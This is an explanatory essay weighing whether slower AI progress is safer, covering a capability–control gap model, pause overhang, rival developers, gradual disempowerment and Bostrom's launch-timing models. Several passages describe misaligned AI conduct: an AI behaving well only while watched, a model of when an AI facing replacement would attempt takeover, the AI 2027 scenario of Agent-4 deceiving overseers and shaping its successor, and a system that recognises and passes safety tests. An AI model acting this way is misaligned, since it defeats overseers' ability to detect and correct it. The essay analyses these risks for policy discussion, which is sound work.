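Slower progress can be safer if it lets developers check each step and decide not to take it. Suppose development takes five steps, each with an independent 10 percent chance of producing a dangerous system. The chance of producing at least one is about 41 percent. If a test catches four out of five dangerous systems, and developers always stop and correct the ones it catches, the risk per step falls to 2 percent and the total risk to about 10 percent. If developers ignore the test because a competitor is close behind, the total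 risk returns to 41 percent.

Many reviews give people no real power to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki write that putting a person in charge of approvals achieves little unless that person has good evidence, enough time to study it, and both the right and the practical ability to change what happens. A slow takeoff can also make stopping harder, because businesses and governments have more time to become dependent on AI.

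Gradual change may provide no obvious moment to stop. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists later examined whether particle collisions at the CERN laboratory could cause a catastrophe. In both cases, they could investigate a single identifiable event beforehand. With AI, each new model may look only a little riskier than the last.

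Deciding in advance when to stop would help. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI supported public standards for when a developer should end a training run or withdraw a model from use, and said that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increase their computing power. Organisations can also keep staff and older systems ready to take over from an AI, so that switching it off remains practical.

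### When capability grows faster than control

Sienicki and Sienicki combine these concerns in a simple model. They define the capability–control gap as G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences and C_control is people's combined ability to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap widens whenever capability rises faster than control, even without a sudden jump.

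Suppose capability starts at 10 points and control at 9, and safeguards stop being adequate when the gap reaches 5. If capability rises by 3 points a year and control by 2, the gap grows by 1 point a year and reaches 5 after four years, even if progress is smooth. If people instead slow capability growth to 1 point a year from the start, while control still rises by 2, the gap closes after one year.

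But control may depend on capability. OpenAI said in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If control always rose two-thirds as fast as capability, halving the growth of capability would also halve the growth of control. The gap would then reach 5 points after eight years instead of four, with capability at 22 points in both cases, so the slowdown would delay the danger without reducing it. Slowing down makes the transition safer only to the extent that control improves with time, staff and political effort, and not just with access to stronger models.

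These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give none of their own. They stress that nobody has a common scale for capability and control, and that a single total could hide a serious weakness. Excellent monitoring, for instance, would not make up for having no way to switch a system off. The gap can also widen for a while without becoming dangerous, or already be dangerous while staying constant. The model shows that gradual progress is not enough for safety, but we cannot use it to work out how slow progress would need to be.

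### Whether there is a second try

Yudkowsky and Soares think extra time with weaker systems will not solve the central problem. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on their book's website, they write that their argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. It requires only that AIs keep improving until they surpass us, and how quickly that happens does not matter much.

Their reason is that people can safely test only AIs too weak to overpower humanity. The first AI that could overpower us would be in a situation no earlier system had faced, and if its alignment failed then, nobody would be left to correct it. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* contrasts learning from your failures with a situation where "failure kills the observer". Even if AIs became more powerful gradually, alignment that worked in the weaker ones would still have to work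 in the first one able to overpower us.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine that they want to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of their country, and that they test him first as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over, but they would need to understand its thinking well enough to know whether it believed them. The AI would also have changed by the time the chance was real, so the researchers would be relying on an untested theory of how its mind develops.

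Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Space probes work even though nobody can retrieve them for repairs, because their designers understand the relevant physics well. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have no comparable understanding of the systems they build.

People who favor gradual progress reply that nobody would promote Bob straight from running a town to running the country. He would start as an intern, then become a manager, a mayor, and the governor of a province. If he had bad intentions, he would have to hide them perfectly in every job, even while still making mistakes in his ordinary work. It seems more likely that people would see a series of increasingly large failures. The last step would also be small, and an AI that had behaved well with nearly enough power to take over might well behave the same with slightly more, just as a machine built in America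 usually works in Australia without having been tested there.

However, a small increase in capability can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a misaligned AI will try to take over as soon as it expects to gain from trying, and it would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding. It would behave well while its chance of success was below 50 percent and attack once the chance rose above that, even if its power had grown smoothly and its chance had only risen from 49 to 51 percent.

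The result changes if the AI has little to lose, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it anyway. If it would lose only a tenth as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it will try once its chance of success passes about 9 percent. Most such attempts would fail and give people a warning, so the argument for small steps is stronger for impatient AIs than for patient ones. Replacing systems quickly might provoke earlier attempts, but it would also leave less time to learn from them.

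Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can recognise a small step. A human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-4, released four years later, had 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That increase of more than a thousandfold did not produce an AI that could take over. Size alone therefore does not show where a threshold lies. This supports their claim that nobody knows how close one might be, but it also means that the comparison with brains can predict little.

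Past success with AI is better evidence against frequent disasters than against a single final one. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest that the world is like this. It also complains that the book describes accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but ignores the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. But a climber on such a ladder would also have had only good experiences before reaching the last rung.

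Pessimists can conclude that slower progress makes no difference only if they assume that the most important faults will stay invisible until an AI can take over, and that no tool or theory developed in the meantime will reveal them. Optimists have to assume that dangerous motives will be detectable earlier, that developers will remove the motives and not just the symptoms, and that good behaviour will continue once an AI is able to take over. Neither set of assumptions has been tested on an AI with that ability. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes a position between them, accepting that an AI takeover is plausible but rejecting Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98 percent likely.

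As far as this objection goes, being unsure which side is right is a reason to take more time. Extra months of testing could prevent a catastrophe if the optimists are right, and are mostly useless if the pessimists are. Suppose that in the earlier five-step example, the tests work on the first four steps and fail on the last. The total risk is then about 17 percent, which is higher than 10 percent but much lower than 41 percent. The advantage shrinks if most of the danger lies in the last step, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

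### Starting early in order to go slowly

Some people who wanted a slow takeoff also wanted it to begin soon. In a 2023 statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive compared four combinations of early or late AGI and slow or fast takeoff. He wrote that many at OpenAI considered an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff the safest.

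A late start with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, since people would also have more time before takeoff began. The argument for starting early was that a late start would make a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023, only a few companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most took the risks seriously. They also needed so much computing power that they were easy to identify. They might therefore find it easier to agree to slow down than a larger, more varied group would later. Starting early would also leave less of an overhang.

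The argument also depends on time during the takeoff being worth more than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems directly and governments can see what they are regulating. Suppose a six-month pause now would shorten the takeoff by three months. Not pausing is better only if a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Nobody knows the actual ratio, which depends on how well people would use the time in each period.

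Critics pointed out that a company can make the takeoff start sooner much more easily than it can make it slow. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought OpenAI had greatly intensified the race with ChatGPT, shortening the time available and making coordination harder. Another asked why Altman was raising money to manufacture more AI chips if he was worried about a surplus of computing power. Both suspected that OpenAI was using the argument to justify what it wanted to do anyway. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compared the statement to an oil company's promise to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

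The Decoder later reported that OpenAI had come to see AGI development as a continuous series of small improvements, and preferred learning from systems in use to planning for theoretical future ones. It noted that this approach also suited the company's commercial strategy. OpenAI thus kept the part of its reasoning that supported steady releases. But if there is no special stage at which the danger changes, it is less clear when the slow part should begin, and OpenAI had said in 2023 that AI projects would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. The argument for an early start also depended on conditions in 2023, when there were few frontier companies. It does not justify hurrying once the takeoff has begun or many competitors have joined.

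### Racing and slowing in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, one in which these mechanisms fail and one in which they work. In the story, an American company uses AI to automate its own research, and its systems go from superhuman programming to superintelligence within months. One of them, Agent-4, begins to undermine its human overseers and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. With a Chinese rival close behind, the company finds signs of this and has to decide whether to continue.

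In the racing ending of AI 2027, the developers make quick fixes and keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own aims, so the developers' method of using each AI generation to make the next one safe works against them. Agent-5 wins the government's trust, people hand over more and more decisions, and the AIs eventually kill humanity when they no longer need it.

In the slowdown ending, the company restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and confirms that Agent-4 has been deceptive. The company then shuts it down, returns to an older model and uses that to develop systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans survive, but a small group ends up with enormous power over the AI.

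Even the slower path reaches superintelligence in about a year, so neither takeoff is slow on Bostrom's scale. The delay helps because people notice the fault, still have the power to switch Agent-4 off, and know how to build a safer replacement. If the replacement had also learned to hide its aims, the same delay could have ended in the same disaster. The outcome is invented, and AI 2027 presents the scenario as exploratory and uncertain. It illustrates how a few months could decide the outcome, but does not prove that they would.

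## How slower progress could add danger

In *AI 2027*, a few extra months help a company find out that its AI is deceiving it. But a delay also gives time to the company's rivals, to chip designers and to anyone who wants to misuse existing AI. Some of the resulting dangers come from slowness itself, and others from slowing down badly, for example through a rule that binds only the most careful developers.

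### The jump after a pause

A common objection to a pause is that it would create an overhang. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. When the ban ended, developers could suddenly use far more computing power without having learned from intermediate systems.

Suppose that each year chips double in computing power per dollar and better methods triple what developers get from each unit of computing power. A fixed budget then goes six times further each year. If both trends continue through a two-year pause, the first model after it could be a 36-fold step up from the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have taken two sixfold steps and could have studied the model in between.

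If the pause slows both trends to a factor of 1.5 a year, the step at the end is 1.5^4, or about fivefold, which is less than an ordinary year's progress. AI would also be about 1.1 years behind where it would have been without the pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful on balance from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks, and the fivefold step supports only the second.

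It isn't clear how much a pause would slow progress in chips. A ban on larger training runs removes one reason to buy them, but companies would still need chips to serve customers. If investors expected a long ban, they might build fewer chip factories, whereas a ban with a known end date could encourage companies to stockpile. A commenter on the same post estimates that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, assuming that chips improve fourfold per generation and three generations arrive in that time. But recent generations of the Nvidia graphics cards in the example came about two years apart, and at that rate the gain would be eightfold.

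Progress in AI methods may be harder to slow than the supply of chips. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), better methods come from experiments that need computing power, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many catalogued innovations researchers could still have discovered under various limits on computing power. It concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow progress in methods dramatically, unless they were 10 to 100 times below what frontier developers used in 2025. Both papers could be right, because a limit on the largest training runs leaves plenty of computing power for small experiments. A pause that limited only those runs would let an overhang of methods build up.

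Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. A commenter on his post suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, as an example. The Americans improved their ships within the weight limits, the British used a loophole, the Italians misreported their ships' weight, and the Japanese eventually left the treaty. This is good evidence that countries evade limits, but it only weakly supports the idea of an overhang, because the approach of war would have caused a naval build-up anyway.

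The risk also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether capability would catch up with its old curve or only resume growing at its old rate, and places the truth somewhere in between. It also asks whether governments would lift the restriction suddenly or gradually. In the 36-fold example, they could restore the missing step by raising the limit sixfold, waiting a year and raising it sixfold again, but only if they kept control after the pause was officially over.

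An overhang might even lower the risk. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed while computing power doubles every six months. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing from it, because people wait while AI is still fairly safe and then move through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because people wait alongside a more dangerous system. The result assumes that a given gain in capability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, which people who worry about overhang deny.

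### Rivals who keep going

A pause that covers only some developers may move the work elsewhere. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that development could go underground or shift to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states. If the rules exempted national security, work could also move from companies into military programmes, where he expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work.

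A leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests if its rival has been copying it. Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead on a capability scale, and the follower gains one point a month from its own research and four from copying. At five points a month, the follower is six months behind. But if the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, so it slows down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the catch-up time as ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Here *δ* is 4/30 and *u* is 4, so catching up takes about 12 months. A leader that kept gaining at least one point a month would never fall behind, although its lead could shrink.

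These numbers roughly match Gan's scenario, which rests on judgments by the *AI 2027* team rather than measurements. A follower that relies more on its own research would catch up sooner. If it were six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would take 4.4 months.

Some national rules could make the world less safe even if they make one country safer. In Gan's model, a monthly cap on risk slows the leading country most towards the end of the takeoff. The second country, which learns about safety only half as fast, can then catch up when AI is already very capable. Rules that reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research avoid this problem by spreading the delay more evenly.

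A pause by the leader alone can still help. In the same model, a 12-month pause cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. But this assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. A two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe under that assumption and a 79 percent chance without it.

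A joint pause would stop either country from openly gaining on the other, but computing power would keep growing in both. A secret programme in the follower country would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Inspectors would therefore have less time to detect cheating as the pause went on. With the costs and benefits Gan assumes for illustration, both countries would find enough inspection worthwhile until about month 19, or month 32 if inspection cost half as much. A joint pause therefore answers the objection about rivals for a limited time, which better inspection would extend.

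### More groups with dangerous AI, for longer

A slow takeoff gives more groups time to build or buy powerful AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, expected developers to license copies of their systems and competitors to catch up. They thought this would keep the balance of power closer to today's and make the future depend less on whether one particular AI turned out to be safe, but they did not think it was clearly better overall.

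Slower progress could give more groups time to build dangerous AI, and each might misuse it or lose control of it. Suppose each group has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If three groups have dangerous AI for one year in a fast transition before someone builds adequate defences, the total risk is about 3 percent. If 20 groups have it for five years in a slow transition, the risk is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Each group's annual risk would have to be more than 30 times lower for the slow transition to be as safe as the fast one.

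In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan also distinguishes two sources of danger: each move to a stronger model, and each month that people live with a model of a given strength. Spreading the same moves over more months leaves the first danger unchanged and adds to the second. In Gan's scenario, rules that stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30 raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. Gan is writing about loss of control, but the same reasoning applies to misuse.

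Defenders can also use the time to fix vulnerable software, prepare vaccines and learn to recognise new kinds of fraud. A year spent just below the level at which AI could help an amateur build a biological weapon is much safer than a year just above it. But pausing work on the most advanced models doesn't stop older capabilities from becoming cheaper and spreading, so developers would need to decide early which models not to release publicly. The fast transition in the example is safer only because three groups hold all the power, which is itself dangerous.

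### The power to enforce a slowdown

Someone has to enforce a pause. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of the US government telling companies to stop any training run above 10^27 computing operations. Companies would register every run above 10^25 in a government database, chip makers would follow rules about their hardware and software, and whoever looks after the hardware would report how much computation it has done. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that combines technical restrictions, tracking and regulators with the authority to act.

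Bostrom worries that such a system could lead toward totalitarianism. A government could use it to cripple political opponents or to reserve the best AI for itself. Reserving the best AI would be a serious danger even if the inspectors did their jobs perfectly, because a government with the sole right to use powerful AI has less need of anyone's consent.

The government would also need greater powers over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better methods make computing power about 3.5 times as effective each year. If that continued for four years, developers could match a model that once took 10^27 operations with about 7 × 10^24, which is below the registration threshold. The government would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller machines. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware,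 and nobody could enforce the pause after that.

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 post, replies that governments have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. Strict controls on one technology therefore need not spread to everything else. The comparison is reasonable for today's largest data centres, which are few, expensive and hard to hide. It would be much weaker if inspectors had to check ordinary offices and homes, which is a reason to keep a pause short or to slow the spread of better methods as well. Refusing to create an enforcer would not guarantee that power stays dispersed either, since the winner of an unmanaged race could have more power than any inspector.

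### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose influence as AI replaces them step by step, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Unlike the earlier objections, this danger doesn't depend on an attempt to slow progress, and it doesn't require a sudden event.

Their argument starts with why society serves human interests at all. People steer it deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But companies, governments and cultures also depend on human work and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more. AI could weaken it in three places:

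- In the economy, about 60 percent of American output goes to pay for labour, and people's wages let them decide what companies produce. If AI does the work, most of that money will stop going to workers unless governments redistribute it.
- In culture, an idea that badly harms its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, so a harmful one would no longer need healthy human followers.
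- In the state, rulers need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and a government that taxed AI companies and used AI police could ignore them almost completely.

When a strong institution tries to correct a weak one, it can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say. In the worst one, they can't afford land, energy or food in an economy that no longer produces for them.

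Slow progress adds the risk that people adapt to each loss of influence before they notice the next. Suppose people make 5 percent fewer of society's important decisions each year than the year before. After 14 years they will make less than half as many as at the start. Reviewers who object only when the number falls by more than 10 percent in a single year will never object, but they would object in the third year if they compared each year with the starting point. This is an objection to slow change that nobody manages. Hurrying would not help, because a fast unmanaged transition would also replace people and would leave them less time to object.

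Managers of a slow transition would have to measure AI's influence on society as well as test each new model before release, because the danger might arise even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and whether laws remain simple enough for people to understand. Governments could then require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AIs may own, tax AI revenue and give people AI delegates to argue for their interests.

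These measures cost money, so companies would try to avoid them, and countries that adopted them could fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. A slowdown would help produce such a plan only if people used the extra time to look for one.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this story includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out resistance. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and they may do so merely because they expect powerful AI to arrive. The result could be a reversal or a major social conflict instead of a smooth decline.

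This is a good reason to expect people to resist disempowerment, but not to expect them to prevent it. Strikes and mutinies work while employers need workers and governments need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to weaken protest later. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when people have the most leverage but the least visible cause for alarm. A slower transition would make that early period longer.

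### Whether creeping dangers get less attention

People may also take a sharp threshold more seriously than a danger that grows gradually. Scientists checked the first atomic bomb test and CERN's particle collisions for catastrophic risks beforehand, but climate change has no such threshold, and decades of warnings have not stopped emissions. A slow takeoff might likewise continue despite warnings, while a fast one might prompt checks like those before the bomb test.

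The evidence for this pattern is thin. In both cases the scientists concluded that the danger was negligible or very unlikely, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped if the answer had been worrying. Stopping a single experiment also costs far less than replacing the world's energy supply, which could explain the difference even if thresholds had no effect.

But governments have sometimes acted without a sudden disaster to prompt them. The damage to the ozone layer built up gradually, yet nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible, which Gan cites as a successful agreement. Biologists and governments have also restricted human cloning. AI may be harder to restrict than cloning or those chemicals, because it is more profitable and has no obvious substitute. If gradual dangers do get less attention, that is another reason to decide in advance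 when to stop.

### Dangers of slowness and dangers of bad enforcement

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Few of these risks come from slowness itself.

| Cause | Entries on Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| Slowness itself | Longer exposure to existing AI and to other risks that better AI could reduce; recession and pessimism that set people against each other |
| The design or enforcement of a pause | A pause that comes too early; rules that add costs but no safety; work moving elsewhere; an exemption for the military; cheating and accusations of cheating; oppressive controls; overhang; a pause that never ends |
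| The campaign for a pause | Discredited warnings if no disaster follows; fiercer competition between states; extremism and polarisation; an industry backlash against safety researchers |

Overhang is in the second row because a pause that also slowed hardware and methods, and was lifted in steps, would leave little overhang. The entries in the third row could happen even if nobody slowed down. They are reasons to campaign carefully, but they do not show that a fast transition is safer. Gradual disempowerment is missing because Bostrom lists the effects of pauses, and gradual disempowerment could happen without one.

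Two entries in the second row conflict on when a pause should come. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would do more good, but a late pause may never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points out that countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1958, made the ban a treaty in 1963 and may never lift it, and that the same may be true of bans on human cloning. A permanent ban on AI would give up the benefits of superintelligence, including any help against other dangers, although the ban would not itself let AI kill anyone.

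Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a developer with a clear lead to pause just before deploying its most powerful system and use the time for extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, so it avoids most of the dangers in the second row. But he thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for such a pause. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk of military control or abuse. A tightly enforced worldwide ban could prevent secret and military programmes, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. For two countries that are almost level, he suggests a more limited pause in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

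## Models that weigh delay against risk

About 170,000 people die every day, and even during a perfectly managed delay, people would go on dying of disease and old age while they waited for a technology that might have saved them. Several philosophers and economists have built models to work out when the extra safety outweighs those deaths. The most detailed model is in Bostrom's 2026 working paper, which also lists the ways a pause could backfire. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient could die before then.

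### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy as long as *x* is below about 97 percent, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

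The limit is this high because success is assumed to add so many years to people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The calculation shows that a small chance of a very long life can raise life expectancy even when early death is far more likely, but not that people should take the gamble. At a risk of 97 percent, each person has a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years and will otherwise die today. That averages 42 years, but few people would swap 40 ordinary years for it. Never launching is also a weak alternative to compare against, since people could wait until the risk was lower. Bostrom has told readers that he did not mean the calculation to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable.

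### How long to wait

In his next model, people choose the launch date. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe at launch is *p*, and safety research reduces it at a rate *s*. If *s* is 0.1, for example, the risk falls by roughly a tenth of its current value each year.

Consider what one more year of waiting does for an average person. The risk falls by *s* × *p*, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m₁, or 1,400 years of life. The person also gets one more ordinary year. On the other side is a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would have given them 1,400 years with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

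*s* × *p*/m₁ + 1 > m₀ × (1 − *p*)/m₁.

Multiplying both sides by m₁ and rearranging gives

*p* > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *s*).

People should therefore wait while the risk is above the value on the right, and launch when it falls to that value. Bostrom reaches the same rule in an appendix by writing out life expectancy for every possible launch date and finding the maximum. (He starts from the fraction *g* by which the risk falls in a year, so his rate is −ln(1 − *g*), which is 0.105 when the risk falls by 10 percent.)

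Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent.

| Rate of safety progress (*s*) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 percent | None |
| 0.1 | 19 percent | About 9.5 years |
| 1 | 2.4 percent | About 3 years |

When *s* is 0.1, the first year of waiting adds about 71 years to the average person's expected life and takes away 17.5. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after 9.5 years the gain and the loss are equal, at about 28 years each. When *s* is 0.01, the first year adds only 8 years and still takes away 17.5, so waiting is never worthwhile.

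The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. Very slow progress lowers the risk too little to justify the lives lost while waiting, and very fast progress soon makes the risk so low that waiting longer gains little. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when the rate of progress, *s*, is about 0.08. It is zero when *s* is below about 0.024.

Higher starting risks justify longer waits. Bostrom gives a wait of 35.5 years for a risk that starts at 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. If a 99 percent risk never falls, the best choice is never to launch. His figures agree with the formula except for one that appears to be a mistake. He gives 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but the formula gives about 31.

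The "best" launch date in these results can still be very dangerous. In the middle row of the table, launching on that date carries nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. It is still rated best because waiting longer would do the average living person more harm than good.

### Discounting and risk aversion

The model so far gives every year of life equal value, however distant. Many economists instead discount future benefits, valuing them less the later they come. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the life people would be risking, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between now and never, the highest worthwhile risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

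Bostrom also considers how good the extra years would be. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, that limit would rise further, to 72 percent. A big enough difference in quality can reverse the effect of discounting. Impatient people usually want to protect the years just ahead of them, but if life after the launch would be much better, they also want it to start soon.

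Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die, even though their expected number of years would be the same as if they didn't play. He captures this by raising the number of years, adjusted for discounting and quality, to the power of 0.74, a typical exponent in health economics. Doubling a person's years then makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. But health economists estimate this exponent from ordinary lifespans, and people might feel differently about a choice between a thousand years and the death of everyone they know.

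The table gives Bostrom's optimal delays for a starting risk of 50 percent. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 percent discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
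| Risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These choices hardly matter if safety improves quickly, but if it improves by 1 percent a year, they determine whether it is best to launch at once or wait a generation. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest is therefore much stronger when safety research is going well.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, and safety research may not progress at a steady rate, so Bostrom separates the time until developers have a system capable of AGI from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can run it under restrictions, look for failures and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress then, which he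 calls a "safety windfall", that would fade as researchers solved the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready today. The risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends, so the lengths come almost directly from a schedule that he made up for illustration. They are not evidence of how long a real pause should last.

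If developers can also choose how fast to reach the capable system, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to get there quickly and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, reaching about 30 percent when the system arrives. If developers could instead build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years on the schedule above, the risk would fall to about 26 percent, and people would get the benefits 3.7 years sooner.

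This plan depends on the pause happening. If developers hurry and deploy the system immediately, the risk stays at 50 percent. Judged by the risk of catastrophe alone, hurrying is better than going slowly without a pause only if the pause is more than about 86 percent likely to happen. Going slowly and then pausing would be safer than either, with a risk of about 15 percent. The competition that speeds up development could also prevent the pause, since a leader with only a few months' advantage could not pause alone for 1.3 years without losing it.

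Other events could change the best length of a pause. Systems close to AGI might help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. Better medicine would be a reason to lengthen it. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom estimates that they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of dying as they would now face in a wait of less than ten years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. If less powerful AI could achieve one, people could get much of the benefit he describes without hurrying towards superintelligence.

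### Letting test results decide

These models assume that people know how dangerous the system is, but in a further version Bostrom assumes that they don't. When the system first exists, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Researchers test it each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly and fairly safe ones mostly pass.

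By the time of the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50 percent to 40 percent. If the system passes, the safer possibilities become more likely and the average falls to about 24 percent, while a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Developers therefore choose a rule instead of a fixed launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that under this rule they launch most systems that start out fairly safe within a year or two, and wait longer with more dangerous ones.

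This version is closest to controlled development because people check the system and can refuse to continue. It also requires the most demanding assumptions, that the tests are informative and that developers act on the results. If a dangerous system recognised the tests and passed them all, passing would be no evidence of safety, and the average would stay at 40 percent.

### Counting future generations

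All these results are based only on people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also includes everyone who might live later. Under that view, extinction is far worse than delay because it would prevent all future lives, while a delay would only postpone some of them.

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on an impersonal view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. If a successful civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1 percent of that time. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.

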